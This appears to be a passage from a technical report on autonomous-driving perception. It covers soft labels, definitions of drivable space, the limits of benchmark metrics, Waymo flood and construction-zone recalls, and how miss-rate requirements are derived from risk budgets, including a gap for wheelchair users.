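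A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each class. If 6 of 11 annotators call the child a pedestrian and 5 call her a rider, her label is 0.55 pedestrian and 0.45 rider. In the 2026 study by Penquitt and colleagues, collecting 11 such answers took about 18 seconds of work per KITTI object, not counting the time to find the object and draw its box.

They also proposed a way to score a detector's probabilities against soft labels. If annotators split 60 to 40 between two classes and the detector reports 90 to 10, they differ by 0.3 and the similarity is 0.7. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, even the closest detector differed from the annotators by about 0.25 on average for objects it had located correctly. Average precision did not reveal this difference.

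Soft labels show an assessor that annotators disagree, but not why. Suppose a label is the share of annotators who call an object human multiplied by the share who say it is standing, the two questions from the 2025 study. If half the annotators take a blurred shape for a human and all of them say it is standing, it gets 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5. A child on a scooter, clearly human but standing according to only half the annotators, gets 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5. A better camera might settle the first case, while the second needs a decision about how to classify people on scooters. An assessor can tell the cases apart if the company keeps the answers to both questions.

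Showing annotators a suggested class first, as the 2026 study did, can also bias their answers. For kitchen objects, the suggested class received an average share of 0.90, compared with 0.73 when different annotators judged the same objects without a suggestion. The study found no such bias for KITTI and corrected for it elsewhere.

Soft labels are also imprecise when they are based on few answers. In the 2025 study, the 95% confidence interval for a label based on 11 answers was 0.41 wide on average. If a tester counts every object with a label above 0.5 as a pedestrian, chance will decide many of the close cases. Penquitt and colleagues found that the cheapest version of their correction method, which asks a single question about whether the object is a pedestrian, introduced more errors into the dataset than it removed.

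### Independent reference sensors

Additional recordings can supply evidence missing from the original image. In *MUSES* (Brödermann et al., 2024), annotators labelled driving scenes in difficult conditions twice. In the second round, they also had other frames from the same sequence and a recording of the same place in normal conditions, which let them fill in areas obscured by raindrops. The dataset marks pixels as difficult where the two rounds disagreed or doubt remained. The work took 4.6 hours per image. A recording from a clear day can show fixed features such as the kerb, but not whether a dark shape in the rain was a person.

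The choice of sensor also affects what counts as an error. *AutoVDC* (2025) lists 39 genuine errors in KITTI's labels, including boxes around objects almost completely hidden from the camera. Those boxes are invalid for testing a camera-based detector, but some of the objects may be present in the 3D data, and they would matter to a planner.

A reference sensor has errors of its own. A lidar scans its surroundings gradually, so it records different objects, and different parts of one object, at slightly different times. A car travelling at 25 m/s moves 2.5 metres during a 0.1-second scan. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that this effect misplaced boxes by up to 2.5 metres in the datasets it examined, and that fast-moving objects were affected most. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s moves 14 cm in the same time, which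 is more than a quarter of a 0.5-metre tolerance.

The reference sensor also has to fail in different situations from the sensor under test. If both are lidars and a man's black coat reflects too little light for either to detect him, he will be missing from both the ground truth and the detector's output, so the miss will not lower recall.

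## What is drivable space?

A planner needs to know where the vehicle can go as well as whom it must avoid. Annotators can usually see where a pedestrian's body ends, even when they disagree about the person's class, but drivable space often has no visible edge, and other objects hide part of it. A requirement to "report the drivable space within 50 metres" is also incomplete without a definition of "drivable".

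### Four meanings of "drivable"

Someone who calls a piece of ground drivable may mean that:

- it is free, because no obstacle occupies it;
- it is traversable, because it will bear the vehicle's weight and give the tyres enough grip;
- it is legal to drive on;
- it is advisable for this vehicle to drive there now.

Suppose a car is travelling along a two-way street after heavy rain. A grass verge runs beside its lane, a tram track lies flush with the asphalt in the lane, and the oncoming lane is empty. Ahead, water fills a dip in the road, and a plastic bag lies just in front of the water.

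| | Free? | Traversable? | Legal? | Advisable now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass verge | Yes | Perhaps not when wet | Usually not | Only to avoid something worse |
| Tram track | Yes | Yes, but wet rails are slippery | Depends on markings and local rules | Yes, if no tram is coming |
| Oncoming lane | Yes | Yes | For overtaking, where markings permit it | Only with a long, clear view |
| Flooded dip | Yes | Depends on the depth | Yes, unless the road is closed | Not while the depth is unknown |
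| Plastic bag | No | Yes | Yes | Usually, if it is certainly empty |

When a bag is the only obstacle in the scene, driving over it is usually safer than swerving. A flooded dip in the road may be free of obstacles and legal to drive through, but deep water could carry the car away.

Sensors can measure whether ground is free and, less reliably, whether it is traversable. Whether driving there is legal depends on signs, markings and local law. The planner normally decides whether to drive there now, which depends on traffic that changes within seconds. If a requirement uses only the word "drivable", the perception team may assume that the planner checks for deep water, while the planner's developers assume that the perception system already has.

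### Labels in camera images

In image segmentation, a model assigns a class to every pixel, and developers can treat the pixels classed as "road" as drivable. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) defines road as the horizontal surfaces on which cars usually drive. This definition depends on usual use rather than on the law or on whether a surface can support a car. A bicycle lane separated only by paint counts as road, even where cars are banned from it. A pedestrian zone closed to cars during business hours counts as sidewalk, although its surface could always support a car. Tram tracks embedded in a street count as road, while grass counts as "terrain", a class described as not meant for driving.

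Annotators outline the most distant objects first, then draw nearer ones over them. Each pixel ends up with the class of the nearest thing in view, so the finished labels omit any road hidden behind a parked van.

The most ambiguous surfaces don't affect the score. According to Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview*, the evaluation leaves out parking areas, separate rail tracks, and a class called "ground", which annotators use for dual-purpose surfaces such as zones that cars and pedestrians share. The plastic bag would probably go into another excluded class, for movable objects that fit nowhere else.

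Some developers define drivable space more broadly. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) presents a method for finding unusual obstacles that counts both road and sidewalk pixels as drivable, because a segmentation model may label an unfamiliar road texture as either. The extra area does little harm in a search for obstacles, but a planner that used it to choose a path might route the vehicle along the sidewalk.

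*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses labels that are closer to what a planner needs to decide. Annotators marked two kinds of area in one frame from each of 100,000 driving videos collected in the United States. The "directly drivable" area is the one the driver is using and has priority on. The "alternatively drivable" area is a lane the driver could change into. On city streets and highways, neither area usually overlaps with other vehicles or objects.

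As Yu and colleagues point out, the two areas look the same and differ only in function. If the car moves one lane to the left, the labels swap. A model therefore has to learn something about right of way as well as the appearance of roads. Residential streets often have no markings, so annotators judge from the surroundings. The definition also leaves unclear whether a driver could "change" into an empty oncoming lane. An overtaking driver could, so two careful annotators might label the lane differently.

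### Labels from maps

A detailed map can supply labels for drivable space without anyone looking at the images. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes nuPlan, a planning benchmark. Its maps contain polygons for lanes, car parks, crosswalks and walkways, and another layer marks generic areas where the vehicle is "allowed to drive", which is the legal sense of drivable.

*LAPTNet-FPN* (2023) converts the nuScenes maps into labels seen from above. It divides a 100 by 100 metre area around the vehicle into 40,000 cells, each 0.5 metres wide, and marks which are drivable area or walkway. The labels for people and vehicles come from the annotators' boxes. If each cell is labelled by what lies at its centre, a kerb that runs parallel to the grid can be off by up to 25 cm.

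One map can label every recording made in the same place, including the ground behind a parked van. But if workers closed a lane with cones yesterday, the map still marks it as drivable, and training penalizes a model that correctly marks it as not drivable.

### Stixels and occupancy grids

Other representations describe free space without needing a definition of a road. A stixel is a narrow vertical strip of the image that covers an obstacle from bottom to top. Software divides the image into columns and finds the nearest object rising from the ground in each one. The free space in that column extends from the vehicle to the bottom of the object's stixel. With columns 10 pixels wide, an image 2,000 pixels wide gives the planner only 200 distances. Engineers can produce the ground truth by projecting lidar measurements into the image, without classifying the obstacles.

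An occupancy grid divides the ground around the vehicle into cells and stores the probability p that something occupies each one. Software usually works with the logarithm of the odds, because it can then combine measurements by adding them:

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(q ÷ (1 − q))

Here q is the probability of occupancy that the latest measurement suggests on its own, and every cell starts at p = 0.5. Suppose q is 0.3 if a lidar beam passes through the cell and 0.8 if the beam hits something in it. Three beams pass through one cell, and a fourth hits something:

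| Measurement | Change in log-odds | New log-odds | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0 | 0.50 |
| Beam passes through | −0.85 | −0.85 | 0.30 |
| Beam passes through | −0.85 | −1.69 | 0.16 |
| Beam passes through | −0.85 | −2.54 | 0.07 |
| Beam hits something | +1.39 | −1.16 | 0.24 |

If the software classifies a cell as free below 0.1, occupied above 0.9 and unknown in between, this cell becomes free after the third beam and unknown again after the fourth. If the threshold for free were 0.25 instead, the cell would become free after the second beam and remain free after the fourth, even though the fourth beam detected something there. A requirement on free space therefore has to state the threshold.

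The addition assumes that the measurement errors are independent. If a lidar beam passes just above a low object ten times, the grid adds the same error ten times, and the estimated probability that the cell is occupied falls each time. A cell that no sensor has measured and a cell with equally strong evidence for and against occupancy both have p = 0.5, so the software has to record separately whether a sensor has measured the cell.

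Engineers can also use lidar to create ground truth for obstacles. *PhysWAM* (2026), which trains a driving model, starts with the boxes annotators drew around objects within 40 metres. It then adds any other lidar points between 0.3 and 3 metres above the ground, up to 25 metres away, and discards isolated points. The lower limit keeps the road surface and most kerbs from counting as obstacles. Any such limit may also exclude a man lying in the road, in which case he appears in the labels only if an annotator has drawn a box around him.

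A ditch has nothing above ground level, so these labels wouldn't mark it as an obstacle. It is literally free space, but a car that drives into it may roll over.

### Traversability off the road

Fields and forest tracks have no lanes, and drivable space there depends mainly on whether the ground will hold the vehicle. Annotators can label this space by hand, as *Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles in Off-Road Environment Using Deep Learning* (2025) does for tracks that have the same colour and texture as the ground around them. They then have to find the track's edge from other clues, such as wheel ruts.

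Developers can also record where a vehicle drove and how much its wheels slipped or its body shook, then use these measurements to label images of the same ground. This measures traversability directly, but only on ground that the driver chose. A patch with no wheel tracks may be impassable, or the driver may have had no reason to go there. The labels also apply only to similar vehicles, since a tractor can cross a wet field that would trap a car. Many systems therefore output a score for how hard each patch of ground is to cross, which a developer can adjust for the vehicle, instead of a yes or no.

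### One street, four sets of labels

The street after the rain gets different labels from each of the main methods.

| | Cityscapes | BDD100K | Map polygons | Occupancy grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass verge | Terrain | Not drivable | Not drivable | Free |
| Tram track in the lane | Road | Directly drivable | Drivable, if mapped as a lane | Free |
| Empty oncoming lane | Road | Unclear | Drivable | Free |
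| Flooded dip | Probably road | Unclear | Drivable | Free or unknown |
| Plastic bag | Not scored | Not drivable, if it counts as an object | Drivable | Occupied, if the lidar detects it |

None of the four reliably warns the planner about the water. The occupancy grid comes closest, because still water can reflect a lidar beam away from the vehicle and leave the cells unknown.

Unknown cells, such as those behind a parked van, are hard to score because the vehicle's sensors receive nothing from them. A map can show the road surface there but not a child standing on it. Engineers can use later frames, recorded once the vehicle has passed the van, but the child may have moved by then. They can also leave unknown cells out of the score, but then a model that reports the space behind every van as free loses no points.

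A planner also needs a rule for unknown cells. If it treats them as free, it may drive into someone, but if it treats them as occupied, it has to slow down before every crest and blind bend. Careful drivers do roughly the latter, keeping to a speed at which they can stop within the space they can see.

### What the benchmark scores count

Segmentation benchmarks apply IoU to pixels or lidar points instead of boxes. Many, including Waymo's *3D Semantic Segmentation*, calculate IoU for each class and then take the mean, called mIoU.

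Even a poor method can get a high IoU for road, since the road usually fills the lower middle of the image. Cordts and colleagues scored several simple methods as controls. Using the same labels for every image gave an IoU of 80.0% for road. Copying the labels of the most similar training image gave 85.3%, and reducing the correct labels to 1/128 of their resolution gave 86.2%. The best model in their comparison scored 97.6%, so a road IoU must be well above 80% to indicate a good method.

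Distance also has a large effect. On a flat, straight road, the stretch of lane between 50 and 100 metres away takes up less than 1% of the pixels that the lane covers between 5 and 100 metres. A model that missed that whole stretch, including a flooded dip 60 metres ahead, could still have an IoU above 99% for the lane.

Recent results come mostly from BDD100K. *Backbone Matters* (2026) compares 52 models that assign a class to every pixel. The best had an mIoU of 62.6%, compared with 56.9% in the original BDD100K paper, though the two tests may differ in detail. Most of the other models classified 78% to 86% of pixels correctly but had an mIoU of only 32% to 44%, because common classes such as road cover most pixels, while mIoU gives every class equal weight. A model with high pixel accuracy and a low mIoU may therefore find the road well but miss almost everything small.

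Newer models that mark the drivable area specifically, such as *TwinMixing* (2026) and *AurigaNet* (2026), also use BDD100K. *TwinMixing* reports its scores on the 10,000 validation images because the labels for the test images aren't public. Developers can check a model against the validation labels while designing it, which tends to inflate the final score.

The mean IoU can also overstate how well a model detects the drivable area if the background is included as a class. Suppose the drivable area covers 20% of an image and a model misses a quarter of that area but makes no other mistake. The IoU is 75% for the drivable area and 94% for the background, so the mean is about 85%.

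Thin boundaries have the opposite problem. *RMT-PPAD* (2025) found that earlier work had trained and tested on lane-line labels of different widths. If the training lines are 8 pixels wide and the test lines are 2, a model that has learned the lines perfectly gets an IoU of 25%. *RMT-PPAD* widens the test labels to match. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) warns that some published results on BDD100K aren't directly comparable, for instance because a model was tested on a mixture of datasets. A gap of a point or two between two papers may therefore come from differences in how the models were tested.

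### Surface terms in the ODD

ODD taxonomies use "drivable area" in yet another way. In *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), the first edition of PAS 1883, the term covers whatever a particular automated vehicle drives on, including pedestrian pathways. The same pavement can therefore be drivable for one vehicle and not for another. In the example ODD for a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, the vehicle may use shared space but no public roads. In another example, the vehicle may use motorways but not tram lanes, emergency lanes or cobblestones.

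The taxonomy has separate terms for the edge of the drivable area, such as a line, a grass shoulder or a barrier, and for the material and condition of its surface. It distinguishes a flooded road, where more water arrives than the drains can remove, from standing water, which collects in a depression. Both terms describe how the water got there, so neither indicates whether a car can drive through it.

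The checklist for the park trial excludes flooding and allows standing water in "small depths only", but doesn't define "small". The written version of the same ODD allows standing water without mentioning depth. A developer who worked from the written version could build a vehicle that drives into water the checklist excludes.

BSI's catalogue entry for *Operational design domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020) lists the edition as withdrawn in March 2025 and replaced by a guide to ISO 34503. ISO's 2022 draft of that standard calls for an objective measurement for every attribute and requires the vehicle to compare current conditions with its ODD as it drives. Under these rules, a water depth limit of, say, 10 cm becomes a perception requirement. It would be hard to meet because a camera usually captures the surface of muddy water and not the road underneath.

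### A ditch and a clear lane

Suppose a lane is 3.5 metres wide and has a ditch beside it. One model extends the drivable area 0.5 metres into the ditch, and another stops 0.5 metres short of the lane's edge. Measured from above, the first has an IoU of 3.5 ÷ 4.0, or about 88%, and the second has 3.0 ÷ 3.5, or about 86%. The dangerous error scores higher because IoU weights a square metre of ditch the same as a square metre of lane.

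Marking a clear lane as blocked can also be dangerous. The car may brake needlessly, or swerve into the oncoming lane to avoid an obstacle that isn't there. A requirement can set separate limits for false blocked area and false drivable area, with the strictest limit on false drivable area near the edge of the lane, where a small steering correction could take a wheel over the edge.

A vehicle can correctly detect that a road may be impassable and still drive on. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a notice on the US road safety regulator's website, the vehicle detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026)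 reports that the water swept the taxi into a creek.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads they might slow down for such water without stopping. The perception function had correctly identified that the water might not be drivable, but the vehicle responded wrongly. Waymo's interim remedy was to restrict where its vehicles could drive in bad weather, partly by changing their maps. This made the affected roads off-limits but did not improve the vehicles' ability to assess the water.

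SFist suggests that the software was probably overcompensating for earlier versions, which had stopped in traffic for small puddles. This is only a guess based on a Reddit video, but a vehicle that can't tell a puddle from a flood does have to risk either stopping for puddles or driving into floods.

### When leaving the lane is safest

Suppose a lorry drifts across the centre line towards the car, and the only way out is onto the grass verge. If the perception function reports only legal lanes as drivable, the planner has no information that the verge is available and can only brake. If it reports all traversable ground as drivable, the planner might also use the verge to get past a queue. An ambulance approaching from behind creates a milder version of the problem, because the car may have to cross a solid line to let it through.

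A single label for drivable space can't work for both ordinary driving and emergencies. An engineer can instead require separate outputs for whether the ground is free, traversable and legal to drive on, and leave the final decision to the planner. Each output then needs its own ground truth and error limits, which makes testing more expensive.

The planner also has to weigh the outputs sensibly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Sometimes the vehicle failed to recognize the zone. In other cases it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, so better perception alone wouldn't have kept it out. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 after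 some had entered closed freeway lanes. A company could prevent such entries by making the vehicle treat every closed lane as a solid wall, but then the vehicle wouldn't enter one even to escape the lorry.

The perception function also has the least training data for the verge. Recordings of normal driving contain few cars on wet grass, so they can't show whether this verge would support a car. At most, a requirement can reasonably specify that the function report the verge as free, illegal and of unknown firmness. The planner can then weigh the risk that the verge might give way against a collision that is otherwise almost certain.

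## How is a perception requirement derived from a hazard?

In the earlier example of a car that fails to brake for a person on a town street, the perception function had to report every pedestrian "early enough". Simple physics determines how early that is. Suppose a driverless car is approaching a pedestrian standing in its lane.

### How early must the function report a pedestrian?

The car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). It starts to brake 0.5 seconds after the perception function reports the pedestrian and decelerates at 6 m/s².

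stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

= 13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² ÷ 12 ≈ 7 + 16 = 23 metres

The function must therefore report the pedestrian before she is closer than 23 metres. If the software needs another half second to confirm a detection, the distance grows to 30 metres. If a wet road also reduces the deceleration to 4 m/s², it grows to 38 metres.

The requirement can only apply to people who are visible to the sensors. If a woman steps out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead, the car will hit her at about 35 km/h even if the function reports her immediately. That case needs a requirement on the planner, which would have to limit the car's speed to about 38 km/h as it passes the van.

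Engineers can also set the limit as a time. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. They published its complete safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a given use. SMIRK must recognize a pedestrian once the time to collision is below 4 seconds. Time to collision is how long the car would take to reach the person if both kept their speed and direction. For someone standing in the lane, 4 seconds corresponds to about 56 metres at 50 km/h and 78 metres at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h.

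With the braking figures above, the 4-second rule leaves about 2.3 seconds to spare at 50 km/h and 1.9 seconds at 70 km/h. Borg and colleagues took the threshold from an earlier system and checked it against braking distances at different speeds. But a person waiting on the kerb isn't on a collision course, so the rule doesn't apply to her until she starts to move, and by then the car may be less than 23 metres away.

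### How many misses are tolerable?

Engineers derive the required reliability of the function from an accepted rate of harm, not from the stopping distance. In an invented risk budget, the company accepts one collision with a pedestrian in 10 million hours of driving. The car must brake for a pedestrian 0.1 times an hour. A miss means that the function fails to report the pedestrian in time for the car to stop. Only 10% of misses end in a collision, because the pedestrian often gets out of the way.

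tolerable miss probability = accepted collisions per hour ÷ (encounters per hour × chance that a miss ends in a collision)

= 0.0000001 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.00001

The function may therefore miss 1 pedestrian in 100,000. Showing 99% recall for wheelchair users with 95% confidence took 299 independent encounters without a miss. The same calculation for this much stricter limit gives:

(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 300,000

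At 0.1 encounters an hour, a test car would need 3 million hours to collect 300,000 encounters, or more than 340 years of continuous driving. If the function misses one pedestrian, the number of encounters needed rises to about 474,000. Even a function ten times better than required, which misses 1 pedestrian in a million, has a 26% chance of missing at least one in 300,000 encounters.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the engineers cautiously assume that every miss ends in a collision, the tolerable rate falls to 1 in a million and the test needs 3 million encounters.

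### From encounters to single images

Developers usually test a detector on single images, while the budget applies to whole encounters. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) try to connect the two in *The missing link*. They point to an earlier safety-case template with two sample claims, one limiting crashes to 89 per million miles and one stating that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. The template doesn't show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

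Their method first divides the accepted crash rate among the hazards that perception errors can cause, and reserves a share for hazards nobody has listed. For each hazard, they multiply three factors, which correspond to those in the invented budget:

- **exposure**, or how often the dangerous situation occurs;
- **misperception rate**, or how often the function makes a dangerous series of errors in that situation;
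- **crash rate**, or how often such a series ends in a crash.

They then split the misperception rate by conditions that make perception harder without changing how the car drives, such as rain or low sun. Suppose 5% of encounters happen in low sun. The function could miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in those encounters and 1 in 200,000 in the rest, and the average would still be just under 1 in 100,000. Developers can use separate limits like these to see where the risk comes from, but the limits also show that the budget allows a pedestrian in low sun to face 20 times the risk faced in other conditions.

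The last step is to calculate how often errors in single images form a dangerous series. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of images, and the car fails to brake only if it misses her in five images in a row. If the errors are independent, this happens in 0.1⁵ of cases, or 1 in 100,000, which is the tolerable rate. But if the detector misses her because of her black coat, it will probably miss her in all five images, and the rate could be as high as 1 in 10. Salay and colleagues make the same distinction for errors in locating a car. They treat errors caused by rain or snow as independent, but not errors caused by a reflective surface, which persist from image to image.

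The test then counts only dangerous errors, such as missing someone within 20 metres, and uses images from the situation and conditions in question. To allow for chance, Salay and colleagues add a margin to the measured error rate m from N images:

upper limit = m + z × √(m × (1 − m) ÷ N), with z = 2.58 for 99% confidence

They suggest this approximation for any test with more than 30 images, but it fails when errors are very rare. If a detector makes no errors in 300 images, m is 0 and the approximation gives an upper limit of 0, which would mean the detector never fails. The exact calculation used above gives an upper limit of about 1% at 95% confidence, so a safety case for rare misses needs the exact calculation.

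### Where published figures come from

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, start with the requirement that a car stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. They derive requirements for the detector from this, many of which Borg and colleagues later adapted for SMIRK.

| Source | Requirement | Reason given |
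|---|---|---|
| Gauerhof and colleagues | Identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 m away | Comfortable stop from 60 km/h |
| Gauerhof and colleagues | Miss a person in no more than 1 of 5 images | The next component ignores changes in a single image |
| Gauerhof and colleagues | Locate a person within 50 cm | Judged to be a sufficient margin |
| SMIRK | 93% accuracy within 80 m | Taken from published guidance, then checked in tests |
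| SMIRK | Miss no more than 7% within 50 m | Inspired by an earlier study |
| SMIRK | At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | Inspired by an earlier study |

The 50 metres can be partly traced to the hazard. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking slows a car by 20 km/h each second. At that rate, a car travelling at 60 km/h would stop in 3 seconds and 25 metres. They don't mention a delay before braking, but one of 1.5 seconds would account for the other 25 metres.

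The 50 cm position limit also conflicts with another of their assumptions, that a person is close to the crossing if she is within 1 metre of it. If she is 0.8 metres away and the detector reports 1.3 metres, the error is within the limit, but the planner may classify her as not intending to cross.

None of the error rates in the table comes from an accepted rate of harm. SMIRK's 93% comes from *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which describes a step-by-step process for building a safety case for a trained component. The guidance uses the figure only as an example of how to phrase a requirement. Borg and colleagues say they validated it empirically for SMIRK, but a system can reach 93% in tests even if 93% isn't safe enough.

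SMIRK's 7% isn't directly comparable with 1 in 100,000, because it is a miss rate for single images and a human driver can still brake. It also fits poorly with another SMIRK requirement, which allows a pedestrian to be missed more than once in only 1% of five-image sequences. If errors are independent, a detector that misses the pedestrian in 7% of images will miss more than once in about 4% of sequences. To meet the 1% limit, it would have to miss the pedestrian in no more than about 3.3% of images.

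Gauerhof and colleagues also tested their requirements on a detector trained with JAAD, a public collection of driving videos. Averaged over different false-alarm settings, the detector missed 29% of pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall and 47% of those between 50 and 75 pixels. Newer detectors may do better, but JAAD would still be unsuitable for testing the main requirement because most of its pedestrians are much closer than 50 metres.

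### How large may a box be?

Gauerhof and colleagues require that each labelled box contain the whole pedestrian and be no more than 10% wider or taller than the smallest box that does. If a label omitted an arm, a detector could appear to locate the person within 50 cm when it hadn't. The size limit prevents annotators from drawing boxes that mark too much free space as occupied.

The 10% rule refers to "all bounding boxes produced", which could mean boxes from annotators or from the detector. Gauerhof et al. and Borg et al. apply it to labels, while Hawkins et al. quote it as a requirement on the trained model. Hawkins et al. also suggest recording a pedestrian's position as the part of the body closest to the roadway, so that the 50 cm limit refers to a definite point.

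Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, propose a different condition, under which a detection is safe if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled box. They assume a planner that keeps the car out of the predicted box but leaves no extra space around it. If the box omits the pedestrian's arm, the car could hit the arm, while an oversized box would only make the car keep further away.

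Suppose a pedestrian fills exactly 40 by 100 pixels and the label fits her perfectly. The table compares three predicted boxes.

| Predicted box | Contains the label? | Within 10%? | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 100, shifted 2 pixels to the right | No | Yes | 0.90 |
| 44 × 110, centred on her | Yes | Yes | 0.83 |
| 76 × 120, centred on her | Yes | No | 0.44 |

The box with the highest IoU fails Cheng and colleagues' condition. For a pedestrian 40 pixels wide, the two rules together allow 4 pixels of extra width, and the annotator may already have used some of it. If the label is 44 pixels wide, no prediction can strictly contain it and stay within 10% of the pedestrian's own width. For a distant pedestrian 12 pixels wide, the allowance is about half a pixel on each side. Few detectors are likely to be that precise, so a requirement that combines the rules needs a larger upper limit or a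 minimum allowance in pixels.

The third box shows the effect of a correction that Cheng and colleagues propose. They measure how much each predicted box in the training data would have to grow to cover its label, then enlarge every future box by the largest factors found. In their example, the software makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high. A perfect box of 40 by 100 pixels becomes 76 by 120, which breaks the 10% rule and counts as a miss at an IoU threshold of 0.5. If the pedestrian is 0.6 metres wide, the planner receives a width of 1.14 metres. That margin may be acceptable on an open road but could block a narrow street.

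Enlarging boxes doesn't help if the detector outputs no box. Cheng and colleagues also assume that the detector behaves in operation exactly as it did on the training data, which they call an extremely strong condition. Even then, their proof failed until they added the premise that each label contains the actual pedestrian, so their argument for the detector also depends on a requirement for the annotators.

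### Budgets instead of lists of situations

*The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) argues that the usual hazard analysis, which starts from a list of driving situations, doesn't work well for automated driving. The number of situations is practically infinite, and how often a car meets each one depends on its own decisions. For instance, a car that slows down near parked vans will need emergency braking less often.

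One proposed method starts with a limit on how often each level of harm may occur. Engineers then divide all possible incidents into types, such as collisions with vulnerable road users below and above 10 km/h, and set a maximum frequency for each type. For each level of harm, the contributions from all the types together must stay below the limit.

Suppose the limit for severe injuries is 10 per 100 million hours. In that time, the company allows 40 slow collisions with vulnerable road users, 5% of which cause severe injury, and 10 fast ones, 60% of which do. The slow collisions account for 2 severe injuries and the fast ones for 6, leaving 2 for all other incidents.

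Engineers can define the incident types so that every conceivable incident belongs to one, which makes the list complete by definition. Warg and colleagues still expect engineers to analyse situations, but the method postpones this work until they design the system. They also leave open what frequency of harm society should accept.

BMW used a risk budget for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, calculate the risk from situations that arise suddenly as follows:

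injury rate = rate of the situation × chance of dangerous behaviour × chance of a collision × chance of injury

The total must be lower than the injury rate of human drivers, with a safety factor added. In one example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours. Rearranging the formula gives the tolerable chance of dangerous behaviour, as in the earlier calculation. Werling and colleagues developed these methods partly because, in their view, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already broken the accepted risk down into requirements for the AI component.

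They also show how redundant sensors can reduce the amount of testing. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. If their failures are independent, the estimated chance that the car doesn't brake is about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops. This is fewer than the 300,000 encounters calculated earlier because it is based on an average estimate, not a limit with 95% confidence.

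The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis. If heavy spray makes two sensors fail at once in 1 of 10,000 encounters, the car fails about ten times as often as estimated, but a test of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of including no such case.

Feifel, who defended a dissertation on camera-based pedestrian detection in December 2025, also calls for a structured safety argument based on verifiable evidence. The evidence in any such argument depends on who counts as a pedestrian.

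### People outside the class

Suppose the company with the invented risk budget doesn't count wheelchair users as pedestrians. Its test car passes 300,000 pedestrians in 3 million hours without a miss, which shows with 95% confidence that the detector meets the requirement of at most 1 miss in 100,000. In the same 3 million hours, the car also meets 1,500 wheelchair users, and the detector misses all of them. If 10% of those misses ended in a collision, the car would hit 150 wheelchair users, which is 500 times the rate the company accepts.

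Wheelchair users are missing from both the encounter count and the miss count, so a more careful calculation wouldn't reveal the problem. Salay and colleagues count an error only where the output differs from the ground truth, and Cheng and colleagues' condition applies only to people with a labelled box. Redundant sensors don't help either if developers trained all the detectors on the same incomplete labels.

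In SMIRK, what counts as a pedestrian depends largely on the simulator's catalogue of figures. Borg and colleagues used eight figures, including a child and a male construction worker, and ran 616 scenarios with each. The system isn't designed to detect people who are sitting or lying on the road. It also has a safety mechanism that rejects camera images unlike its training data, to prevent unnecessary braking. Even if the detector recognized a wheelchair user, this mechanism might discard the detection.

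A risk budget based on harm is more robust at the top level. In Warg and colleagues' scheme, hitting a wheelchair user counts as a collision with a vulnerable road user, however the detector classified the person. But engineers would discover the gap only after a collision, unless they also used the broader category when writing the perception requirement and collecting the test data.

Gauerhof and colleagues found such a gap before any collision. They required the data to include the types of pedestrian that may use crossings on UK roads. When they checked JAAD against this requirement, they noticed that it had no people with disabilities. The check worked because they asked who might be at a crossing rather than whether the existing labels were correct, but it still depended on a reviewer thinking of the missing group.

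Once the company includes wheelchair users, it has to decide how much evidence to require for them. Showing a miss rate of 1 in 100,000 for this group alone would take 300,000 encounters, or 600 million hours of driving at the rate above. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would need only about 3,000 encounters. Wheelchair users account for about 0.5% of all encounters, so that limit would use only half of the overall budget, but each of them could face 100 times the risk that the company accepts on average.

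## Can perception errors be judged by their effect on driving decisions?

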